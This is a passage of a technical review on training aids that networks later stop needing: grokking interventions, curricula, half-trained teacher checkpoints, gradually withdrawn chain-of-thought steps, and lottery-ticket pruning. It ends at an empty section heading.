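In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), an extra term in the loss pushed the network's internal representations toward the true structure of the task. The fastest run generalised after 2,000 epochs, 2.75 times sooner than the same seed without the extra term, but many other runs stalled. With a scrambled version of the structure, none of 20 runs generalised. The extra term also enlarged the weights, so the researchers imposed the same growth on ordinary training, and none of those 15 runs generalised either. The speedup therefore came from the right structure, not from merely disturbing training or enlarging the weights.

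### Removing the delay without adding data

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that keep the training examples the same and change what the network does after fitting them. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced much of the delay before generalisation to the same kind of growth in output scores that Kanavalau and colleagues had to restrain when they removed the final layer normalisation. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores keeps lowering the loss without changing any answers.

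Prieto and colleagues found that the gradients soon pointed largely in this useless direction. Without weight decay, the scores eventually became so large that rounding erased the differences between them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. The loss on the affected examples then became exactly zero, much of the gradient vanished, and learning stopped. Replacing softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with one that grows more slowly let networks grok without weight decay, although their weights grew considerably.

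To remove the delay itself, they changed the training rule so that it discards the part of the gradient that merely scales the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (gradient − the part of it parallel to the weights)

With this rule, networks generalised without overfitting first. On subtraction modulo 113, one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. For these tasks, this is close to a successful prevention test, because the same network learned from the same data without a memorising phase. It is strong evidence against the idea that memorising had to come first. However, the networks could still memorise, so they may have stored some examples while they learned to generalise.

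Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the network's design instead. One version keeps all activations the same length, so the network can store information only in their direction. On addition modulo 113, this network generalised after 2,480 epochs on average, compared with 54,160 for the ordinary one. Its training and test accuracy rose together. Part of that gap in speed reflects a low learning rate, since at a higher rate the averages were 820 and 7,800. The faster networks still relied on a few frequencies, as the ordinary ones did, so they had not found an unrelated shortcut.

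In the other version, Yildirim forced attention to weight all positions equally. This also removed the delay, in all ten runs. An ordinary network can use attention to treat 50 + 70 differently from 70 + 50, which may help it memorise particular pairs, but the order doesn't affect the sum. Both changes may have worked by making the rule easier to learn rather than by making memorising harder. Either way, the networks learned addition without a separate memorising phase.

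Two other interventions disturbed the memorising phase. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, found that a network's weights almost stop moving once it has memorised its training examples. They then repeatedly swapped about 1% of the weights in each layer at random, rejecting any swap that did severe damage. The network generalised substantially sooner, and adding large random noise had a similar effect. If the memorising phase had been building something delicate that the rule depended on, random swaps should have delayed generalisation.

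The second result comes from a review of explanations for grokking in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026). Networks often start to represent all examples of a class almost identically while they are still memorising. When researchers suppressed this pattern, the networks generalised anyway, which rules out one way the memorising phase might have helped.

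### Where the evidence runs out

Memorising first does not guarantee that a network will generalise later. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a single run in which a transformer memorised its arithmetic examples and still got none of the held-out cases right after 1.5 million steps.

The word "grokking" may also cover several different processes. Leon describes networks that eventually generalised on a task with some deliberately wrong labels while still remembering those labels, so the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues saw is not always part of grokking. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar delayed drop in test error in a linear network that cannot memorise its examples at all. The delay in that network must have another cause, and a finding about modular addition may not apply to it.

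Yildirim's own results depend heavily on the task. On combining permutations of five objects, where order matters, ordinary networks memorised first and then generalised in 8 of 10 runs. The networks with fixed-length activations also memorised perfectly, but none generalised within 100,000 epochs. Their failure is therefore no evidence that memorising is necessary, and it shows that the constraint doesn't in itself prevent memorising. On addition, the constraint probably let the network find the rule first, while on permutations it seems to have made the rule harder to find. Testing whether memorising helps with permutations would require suppressing it without also making the rule harder to find.

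## Curricula, teacher checkpoints and written steps that are later withdrawn

Some possible training aids, unlike memorising, lie outside the network, in the examples it sees or the answers it learns to match. They are gone once training ends, so the finished network contains no such part to ablate. An experimenter can instead leave them out of a training run to see whether the network learns without them.

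### Easy examples first

Curriculum learning means showing a network its training examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a formal definition. If P(z) is the probability of example z in the full training data, then at stage λ of the curriculum the network sees it with probability

Q(z) ∝ W(z) × P(z)

Each example z has a weight W(z) between 0 and 1 that depends on the stage of training. The weight starts higher for easy examples and never falls. The variety of examples must also grow from stage to stage. Every weight reaches 1 by the final stage, so a curriculum always ends with ordinary training on the full data.

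Bengio and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The curriculum began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. Across 20 seeds, error was lowest when networks spent half of the 256 permitted epochs on the simple shapes. These networks had seen more images than those trained only on the full range, so the researchers also trained networks on both sets mixed together. The mixture still gave clearly higher error than the best curriculum, and training on the simple shapes alone gave poor results, so the simple shapes evidently helped by preparing the networks for the harder ones.

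Later results were much less encouraging. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 image classifiers. They tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, each with the easiest images first, the hardest first, or a random order. The random order was a control, because a growing training set might help regardless of order. The best of 180 schedules will look good by chance, so they compared it with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs. In training of normal length, no order gave a statistically significant improvement.

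Easy-first order did help when Wu and colleagues cut training from 100 epochs to five or one, and when some labels were wrong. Wrongly labelled images tend to look difficult, so the curriculum probably postpones them. They also found that similar networks learn images in much the same order without any curriculum, so sorting the images by difficulty may add little to what training already does.

Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, which resembles the short-training condition. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 language models on up to 100 billion tokens. Models trained with curricula matched the performance of ordinary training in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Using a curriculum only as a warm-up before random ordering gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%.

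Other studies are less positive. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) notes that sorting text by human ideas of difficulty has not consistently helped when data is scarce. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that models trained on differently ordered data pass through the same broad phases. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of five stages, although the comparison used only one random order. On ordinary data, then, curricula mostly speed up learning, and networks usually reach similar results without them.

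### A search among a billion sets

An aid can matter far more in a task with no credit for partial progress. In sparse parity, the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to find out which k numbers matter. With d = 100 and k = 6, there are 1,192,052,400 possible sets.

Labels give almost no information about whether a guess is partly right. Suppose a learner has identified five of the six relevant inputs. The sixth is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the product of the five agrees with the label exactly half the time, as would the product of five irrelevant inputs. No input or product of inputs is correlated with the label except the product of all six relevant ones.

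Gradient descent has the same difficulty, even though it doesn't test the sets one by one. The slopes of the loss for relevant and irrelevant inputs differ only slightly, and random variation between examples hides the difference. Averaging over B examples reduces this variation by a factor of √B, so detecting a difference of size s takes roughly 1/s² examples. For networks of moderate width, the number of examples needed to find the relevant inputs from labels grows at least as fast as dᵏ⁻¹. In this case, that is 100⁵, or 10 billion, ignoring constants.

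*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network must first find the relevant inputs and then learn to multiply them. Accuracy stays on a plateau during the search, then jumps, because multiplying six known inputs is comparatively easy. A wider network can search in more places at once, so it leaves the plateau sooner. In the paper's main experiment, a network with 50,000 hidden neurons began to improve after about 9.7 million steps and finished its jump by about 10.8 million.

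The search would be much easier if each relevant input were individually correlated with the answer, since the learner would need only 100 checks. Suppose the answer matched each relevant input 55% of the time, a correlation of 0.1. With 2,500 examples, the correlations of the irrelevant inputs would typically differ from zero by about 0.02, so the six relevant ones would stand out clearly.

### The half-trained teacher

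A half-trained network can supply such a signal. In distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network instead of the original labels. The usual method uses the teacher's final checkpoint, but in progressive distillation the student first learns from a series of earlier ones.

Panigrahi and colleagues used the network with 50,000 neurons as the teacher and one with 100 as the student. They made the teacher's outputs almost all-or-nothing, so the student received the teacher's top answer but not its confidence. This rules out the usual explanation for why distillation works, that a teacher's uncertainty carries more information than a plain label.

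While the teacher's accuracy was jumping, its predictions were much more strongly correlated with each of the six relevant inputs than with the other 94. This correlation faded with further training, because a teacher that computes the product perfectly gives the true labels, which are uncorrelated with any individual input.

To test whether the signal helped, they trained students for a million steps on one intermediate checkpoint and then switched them to the final one.

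| Intermediate checkpoint | Stage of the teacher's jump | Did the student reach 100% accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million steps | Beginning | No |
| 10.2 million steps | Middle | Yes |
| 10.8 million steps | End | No |

The checkpoint at 10.8 million steps was the most accurate of the three but didn't help. Students with 1,000 neurons gave similar results. Within this training budget, the middle checkpoint fits the definition of a scaffold, because the student learned with it and not with the others, and no longer needed it once the final checkpoint replaced it. For the teacher, the same signal was only a transient structure. It appeared because the teacher had started to find the relevant inputs, and nobody tested whether the teacher would have learned without it.

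The signal can also come from combinations of inputs. A teacher trained with a higher learning rate showed no clear difference between relevant and irrelevant inputs taken singly, but it did show one for pairs and triples. Its middle checkpoint still sped up the student most. There are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, so this search is also far smaller than a search through a billion sets.

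However, Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism other than the correlation may also be involved. Transformers showed the same fading signal, and one intermediate checkpoint was again enough to speed up a student. But in one transformer teacher, the correlation with the relevant inputs rose a second time, and a checkpoint from that second rise gave no speedup. A more direct test would remove the correlations from a helpful checkpoint's answers while leaving its accuracy unchanged.

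### What the theorem proves

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that an intermediate checkpoint can reduce the number of examples a student needs. Suppose the final teacher has a loss of at most about d⁻ᶜ, where c is at least 1. A student that learns first from the intermediate checkpoint can reach a loss of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples proportional to

k² log(dm/δ) + 2ᵏ d² k⁴ log(k/δ) / ε²

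where m is the student's width. A student that learns only from the final teacher needs at least about d^min(2c, k−1) examples.

The first term is the number of examples needed to find the relevant inputs, and it grows only with the logarithm of d. The second is the number needed to learn to multiply them. For six relevant inputs, the student that has only the final teacher may need d⁵ examples, while the other student needs a number that grows as d².

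The size of this gap depends on how fully the teacher has been trained. An imperfect final teacher may still have correlations of up to d⁻ᶜ with single inputs, and detecting correlations of that size takes about d²ᶜ examples. If c is 1, the lower bound is only d², so the theorem shows no advantage in how the number of examples needed grows with d. With six relevant inputs, the full gap appears only when c is at least 2.5.

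The proof also makes several simplifying assumptions. Both networks have one hidden layer, whose weights are trained first while the output weights stay fixed. The output weights are then trained while the hidden weights stay fixed. The intermediate checkpoint comes from the end of the teacher's first stage, and the student is about 2ᵏk neurons wide. The analysis uses large batches in the first stage, whereas the experiments used one example at a time. The theorem counts only the student's examples, but the hard search still takes place in the teacher. The proof allows the teacher about dᵏ⁺⁷ᐟ³ examples, though this bound is probably loose.

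### From parity to language

Language has no fixed set of relevant inputs, so Panigrahi and colleagues looked for an easier task that a teacher might pass on in the middle of training. They used text generated by an artificial grammar and trained BERT-style transformers to fill in hidden words. To measure how much a network relied on nearby words, they compared its predictions with those words visible and hidden:

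reliance on neighbours = distance between (prediction with only the target word hidden) and (prediction with its neighbours hidden too)

The teacher's loss fell steeply after about 5% of its training. Its reliance on neighbours peaked at step 1,000, in the middle of this drop, then declined as it learned to use longer context. Students that learned from one intermediate checkpoint and the final one did best when the intermediate checkpoint came from this peak. Students trained on a series of checkpoints ended up relying less on neighbours and representing more of the grammar's structure than students taught only by the final teacher.

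BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books, showed a similar pattern. Its reliance on nearby words again peaked during the steep drop in loss, when Chen and colleagues found that its grammatical attention heads form. A student with 4 attention heads per layer predicted hidden words more accurately after learning from a 12-head teacher's successive checkpoints. The theorem doesn't cover these cases. Nearby words plausibly play the same role here as single inputs do in parity. The evidence for this is the timing of the peak and the students' results, but a half-trained language model also differs from a finished one in many other ways.

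### Withdrawing written steps

A curriculum can also make the answers gradually harder to produce. Language models often solve a problem more reliably if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) points out that these steps show the model how to do the task during training and give it somewhere to store partial results when it answers a question. The steps act as a scaffold in the first role and as a working part in the second, so removing the steps can separate the two roles.

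For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The model reads and writes numbers with their last digit first, so it begins by learning to produce "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then "8 0 4". Training then removes the steps from the left. The model next learns to produce "4 + 0 6 3" before the answer, then "+ 0 6 3", and eventually the answer alone. At each stage, the loss is

loss = −log P(remaining steps and answer, given the question)

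The table shows how often GPT-2 Small multiplied two numbers of equal length correctly.

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the written steps | Steps always written | Answers only, from the start | Steps gradually withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The models in the last two columns all answer without writing anything first. GPT-2 Small can therefore represent a method for multiplying nine-digit numbers in a single pass per output digit, but ordinary training on questions and answers doesn't produce it.

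The speed of removal mattered here, as it did when Yang and colleagues removed a positional aid from a small transformer. When Deng and colleagues trained on seven-digit numbers, removing 8 tokens per epoch worked, but removing 16 did not. They also had to reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that adapts step sizes to past gradients, each time they removed more tokens. They occasionally removed extra tokens early to make the next stage less abrupt. Even so, accuracy on seven-digit numbers fell to zero at one point before recovering. On nine-digit numbers, one of two runs that differed only in their seed never recovered, so not every run reaches the 99% in the table.

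The written steps are not strictly necessary either. Deng and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that was trained on answers alone and multiplied five-digit numbers with 90% accuracy, and a version of GPT-2 Small that learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. That mixture may have served as a kind of curriculum.

Withdrawing the steps lowers accuracy much more on school word problems. Mistral 7B solved 68% when it wrote its steps, 51% when training had gradually withdrawn them, and 38% when it had trained only on answers. For the smaller Phi-3, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%. On these problems, the models largely still needed the written steps after training, as a place to keep partial results. Similarly, GPT-2 Small could not do all the steps of 11-digit multiplication internally, although its accuracy stayed above 70% when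 it still wrote some of them.

### What the finished network computes

A network that multiplies without writing out the steps must do the intermediate work internally. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for that work in a transformer with two layers of four attention heads. After training on written steps that were gradually removed, it multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. A network of the same design trained only on answers stayed at about 1%, and one with 12 layers did no better.

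Long multiplication produces each digit from a running sum. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, then

running sumₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from the previous digit

At each position, the last digit of the running sum becomes that digit of the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the units are 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds are 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. The middle digits of a longer product are the hardest because they combine the most pairs of digits.

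The successful network no longer writes out the steps, but it still computes partial products. Each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at that position in the text. When the network produces a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the products it needs. A linear readout could recover the running sum far more accurately from this network's activations than from those of the network trained only on answers.

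The network trained only on answers learned the first two digits and the last, then the third, but never the middle ones. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. The middle digits kept producing gradients, yet their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck at a solution that doesn't combine enough of the digits.

They then taught the same network without any written steps by adding a term to the loss:

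total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

A small linear readout made the prediction from two second-layer heads. With this addition, the network reached 99% accuracy. The readout plays no part in producing answers, so it can be discarded after training. The written steps were therefore one of at least two aids that work, and both supply information about the intermediate quantities. The finished networks resemble each other, but the one trained with the extra loss also has a head that attends to all the required digits at once.

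Laying out the input differently may remove much of the need for help. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks difficult because transformers read the digits as a single line. Arranging the products of digits in a two-dimensional grid makes each step depend only on nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is then enough. The written steps compensate for a poor match between the task and the network, so a claim that they are needed applies only to a particular design.

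### A proof that withdrawn steps can help

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about written steps for a version of parity in which the number of relevant inputs k grows in proportion to the total number n. A method with even slightly inaccurate gradients cannot do meaningfully better than chance on this version from the labels alone if its numbers of examples and training steps grow no faster than a power of n.

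Written steps build up the product two values at a time. If the relevant inputs are a, b, c and d, the steps are ab and cd, followed by the answer abcd. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so the network can find those values without searching through complete sets of relevant inputs. With 30 inputs, 16 of them relevant, there are 145,422,675 possible sets but only 435 pairs of inputs.

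In the first stage of training, the network sees all the steps, and its first layer learns ab and cd. Training then replaces those two values with zeros, and the second layer learns to combine the values that the first layer now computes itself. This takes log₂k stages, one per layer, with slightly more than n² examples in each. The finished network gives the answer in a single pass without any written steps. Huang and colleagues thus show that written steps can make a solution learnable and then be removed without loss.

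The result depends on a network built to suit the task. Fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the product, a mask limits what each position can attend to, and a fixed function multiplies pairs. Training also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers, which keeps earlier layers from changing once they have learned. The network still has to learn which inputs matter, but the structure of the calculation is built in. In a test with 30 inputs, 16 of them relevant, the loss rose briefly each time training removed written steps, and the network finished with 100% accuracy.

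### A procedure that outlasts its supervision

The supervision can also apply to a network's internal states, without any written text. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) altered a 24-layer language model so it could run its middle 12 layers repeatedly. The model had to follow a chain of rules. For example, if Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, then three steps from Ben lead to Kai. During training, a readout checked the model's state after every loop, so the model learned to reach Max after one loop, Eve after two and Kai after three.

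For the last 1,000 training steps, the loss counted only the final answer, so the model could have changed how it reached that answer without raising the loss. On new problems of one to four steps, 625 of 640 states (97.7%) were still right. Shapiro also ran the loop more times than a problem required. Of the 384 extra states, 357 held the next name in the chain and only one repeated the answer. The model had evidently learned to apply the rule once per loop, since a model that had learned to find the answer and stop would have kept repeating it.

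A version that trained about 6 million added weights and left the original weights unchanged kept 636 of 640 states correct. In another experiment, a model supervised on chains of up to 12 steps solved 70% of 18-step chains but only 11% of 22-step chains.

These results show that the procedure persisted after its supervision ended, but not that the supervision was needed. Testing that would require training the same looped model from the start on final answers alone. An ordinary model of the same size, trained to answer directly, solved 28% of a larger set of problems, compared with 84% for the looped model. But the ordinary model had no loop and a different training history, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervision.

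The test of persistence was also mild. The procedure already gave the right answers, so the loss put little pressure on the model to change it. Grading final answers may also have indirectly helped preserve the intermediate states, because the state after one loop is also the final answer to a one-step problem.

Training on a conflicting task, by contrast, quickly reduced accuracy on the original one. Shapiro began teaching the version with 6 million trained weights to follow the rules backward, while a quarter to a third of the training examples still came from the original task. Within 100 steps, accuracy on the worst-affected group of original problems had fallen to about 9%, though the model had barely begun to learn the new task.

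## Lottery tickets: weights that help training and can then be deleted

Many of a network's weights may be temporary aids, like the curricula and written steps in its training data. Pruning means deleting weights by fixing them at zero. Engineers can often prune 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy if they train the remaining weights further. Researchers call a network with few remaining weights sparse and the full network dense.

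A sparse network is usually less accurate when researchers keep only the connections that survived pruning, give them new random weights and train again, which limits the computation that could be saved by training it sparse from the start. The deleted weights therefore resemble a scaffold, since removing them after training reduces accuracy only a little, and less than leaving them out from the start. Leaving them out means training fewer weights, missing the early steps of dense training and choosing the connections in advance, and any of these could explain the lower accuracy.

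### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found sparse networks that do train well from the start. Their hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, from the same starting weights, for at most the same number of steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, and they find it by iterative magnitude pruning:

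1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as small as required, then train it one last time.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the share left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% after two rounds and about 10.7% after ten. A network that began with 266,000 weights would have about 28,600 after ten rounds, and finding and training this ticket would take eleven complete training runs. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still gives 20% per round as the typical rate. The record of which connections survive is called the mask.

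Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) 38% sooner than the dense network. With 13.5% left, it was over 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the dense network. Its performance fell back to the dense network's level only when about 3.6% remained.

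A control network kept the same mask but started from new random weights. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket with its original starting weights learned about 2.5 times faster than the control and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the mask alone could not explain the ticket's success. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best tickets from three convolutional networks learned 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than the dense networks and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

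On these small tasks, a network evidently doesn't need all its weights to learn, provided it has the right few. But Frankle and Carbin had to train repeatedly, starting with the dense network, to find them. In a deeper network, VGG-19, they found winning tickets at the usual learning rate only by raising the rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps. With up to 80% of its weights deleted, VGG-19 could match the dense network even when the remaining weights started from new random values. The choice of starting weights mattered only when much less of the network remained.

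### Rewinding to an early checkpoint

For larger networks, the solution was to reset the surviving weights to an early checkpoint instead of their starting values, which researchers call rewinding. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated why this works. They copied a network at some step of training and trained both copies to the end, showing them the images in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of final weights in every proportion and measured the error of each mixture:

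barrier = highest error of any mixture − average error of the two trained networks

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that every point on the straight line between their weights is a good solution. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable at a given step if copies made at that step end up connected in this way, with a barrier of at most 2 percentage points. From then on, the order of the data doesn't affect which connected region of solutions the network reaches.

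Only LeNet was stable from the start. In the larger networks, copies made at step 0 ended so far apart that some mixtures of them did no better than guessing. This agrees with the finding, described earlier, that tiny disturbances early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge. For heavily pruned networks, the table shows the accuracy they reach when trained from their starting weights alongside the point at which they become stable.

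| Network and images | Dense network | Ticket with its original starting weights | Same mask, new random weights | Ticket becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | At the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 0.8% of the way through training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 5.5% |

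In the last three networks, the original starting weights gave essentially no advantage over new ones. But the ticket matched the dense network when Frankle and colleagues rewound its weights to about the point where it became stable. The changes to the learning rate that had made tickets work from step 0 also made them stable from step 0.

A plausible reason is that the mask comes from the end of one run. If a different data order can lead the next run to a different solution, the mask keeps the wrong connections for that solution. Stability and accuracy are consistently correlated at high sparsity, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

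Early training was not enough without the right mask. When Frankle and colleagues deleted random weights from the same early checkpoints, the larger networks did not become stable or match the dense network at these sparsities. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that later work used rewinding to find tickets in transformers too.

### Luck, information and relearning

Frankle and Carbin suggested that a winning ticket trains well because its starting weights happen to suit the task. On this view, dense networks are easy to train because they contain so many possible subnetworks that at least one is likely to start with suitable weights. They described this as an untested conjecture.

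Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that a ticket's weights can take new values and still train well if they keep their original signs. They also found masks that raised the accuracy of an untrained network to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10% for guessing. Choosing which weights to delete can therefore achieve part of what training does, so the mask isn't just a record of which weights were lucky. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies a small model whose features researchers can read directly, and likewise concludes that a ticket consists of a mask together with the initial values of the weights it keeps.

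*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines what information a mask made at the end of training provides to a network near the beginning. It treats each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Deleting weights confines the network to a slice of that space. Most slices with few dimensions miss the region of good solutions, but a useful mask picks out one that passes through it.

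In the experiments, each successful ticket was linearly connected to the slightly larger one before it. This connection disappeared at the sparsity where tickets stopped matching the dense network. The rewound weights were also moved in a random direction, by the same distance that the next round of pruning would move them, and training still returned to the same region wherever pruning succeeded. The mask therefore supplies a suitable slice of weight space, and the early training steps make the network robust enough to find the good region within it.

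This picture also explains why pruning has to be gradual. For a random slice, Paul and colleagues estimate the smallest number of dimensions that is likely to meet the good region as

d\* = D − sum over i of rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

D is the number of weights before the deletion, R is how far the deletion moves the network from its current solution, and rᵢ is how far the good region extends in direction i. If every rᵢ equals R, each term in the sum is one half, and the network can lose up to half its weights. If every rᵢ is a third of R, each term is 0.1, and the limit is 10%. The good region gets narrower as pruning continues, so a cut that is safe in an early round may be too large later. Retraining between rounds helps because it produces new small weights, which can be deleted without moving the network far. In one experiment, Paul and colleagues used this idea to choose the size of each cut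 and reached the same sparsity in 7 rounds instead of 11.

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) describe what happens next more simply, as the ticket relearning the solution it came from. They pruned 80% of the weights in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then used the mask to train new networks.

| Network with 80% of weights deleted | Accuracy | Predictions that differ from the pruned network's |
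|---|---|---|
| Ticket, rewound to an early checkpoint | 75.7% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.2% | 20.3% |
| Networks trained and pruned independently | 75.7% | 16.2% |

The pruned network scored 75.6%. The ticket was linearly connected to the pruned network and finished more than five times closer to it than the networks with new random weights did. The independently pruned networks were just as accurate but differed more in their predictions, so accuracy alone does not explain the ticket's similarity to the pruned network.

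Frankle and Carbin found that a winning ticket's weights move further during training than other weights, so the ticket isn't already trained. This is compatible with relearning, because starting weights can make a solution reachable even when they are far from it. Relearning also fits Paul and colleagues' account, in which the mask and the early checkpoint guide training back to a region that the previous run found. Luck plays a smaller role in both accounts, and a ticket's starting weights may look lucky mainly because someone selected them after seeing where they led.

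### Giving a mask to a different network

If the mask contains useful information, it should also work in a network with different starting weights. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suspected that it usually doesn't because equivalent neurons occupy different positions in different networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what a network computes. The fifth neuron in one network may do the same job as the twelfth in another, so a mask copied position by position would give the twelfth neuron the wrong connections.

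Researchers trained two dense networks from different starting weights, matched their neurons by comparing activations, and rearranged the first network's pruning mask to fit the second. They then applied the rearranged mask to an early checkpoint of the second network.

| Network | Ticket in its own network | Rearranged mask in a new network | Unchanged mask in a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 97% deleted | 96.1% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
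| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 90% deleted | 70.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

In the wide network, which has 16 times the usual number of channels per layer, rearranging the mask recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that much of the mask's value doesn't depend on one lucky set of starting weights. On ImageNet, rearranging recovered only 1.6 of the 6 lost points, perhaps because the matching was less accurate. It also helped little when the wide network started from its random weights, without early training. Accuracy was then 95.1% with the rearranged mask and 94.9% with the unchanged one.

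The networks with rearranged masks also made more varied predictions. With an ordinary ResNet-20, they disagreed on 10.7% of test images, compared with 3.5% for repeated runs of one ticket. This supports Evci and colleagues, since a ticket that always returns to the same solution should vary little. The method shows that a mask can be transferred, but it requires two complete dense training runs, so it doesn't show that dense training is unnecessary.

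### Staying sparse throughout training

Dynamic sparse training provides a more direct test, because the network is never dense. It starts with a small random set of connections. At regular intervals, the training program deletes the weakest ones and adds the same number of new ones elsewhere. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, proposed that such a network can benefit from many weights by trying them at different times, which they call in-time over-parameterisation. They measure it as

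explored share = number of different weights used at any point in training / number of weights in the dense network

A network that uses only 20% of the possible weights at a time could therefore still use nearly all of them at some point during training. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Training method | Accuracy with 80% of weights missing | Accuracy with 90% missing |
|---|---|---|
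| Fixed random connections | 72.1% | 67.7% |
| Changing connections, standard method | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| Changing connections, more exploration | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| More exploration, twice the training time | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Gradual pruning of a dense network | 75.6% | 73.9% |

The dense network scored 76.8%, so a network with 80% of its weights missing at every training step can match it if trained for twice as long. The researchers estimate that this still takes 16% less computation. The doubled training time makes the comparison less even, but in three smaller networks, longer training did not improve the dense versions.

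In these smaller networks, Liu and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came only from longer training. When they stopped changing the connections after the normal training time but kept training, final accuracy was much lower than when the connections kept changing. Changing connections too often also reduced accuracy. Some networks that changed them every few steps tried every possible weight but did worse than networks with fixed connections, because new weights had no time to grow before the next deletion.

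The method behind the ImageNet results still uses some information from the dense network, because it occasionally calculates gradients for all the missing weights to choose new connections. A version that adds connections at random avoids this. In small networks it matched dense training with at most 5% of the weights, but in ResNet-50 with 80% of the weights missing it reached only 72.9% accuracy in the normal training time.

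Later work narrows down when dense training helps. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) studied a method that begins with a dense warm-up and then alternates between sparse and dense phases. In an image classifier, most of the weights in the final sparse network had their final signs by the end of the warm-up. Later sign changes happened mainly in the dense phases, when deleted weights returned and received large gradients. The researchers then replaced the later dense phases with ones that trained only the current connections and a small number of missing weights with large gradients. This matched the original method on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with much less computation. They kept the dense warm-up, so their result doesn't show whether it is necessary.

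### Extra weights in language models

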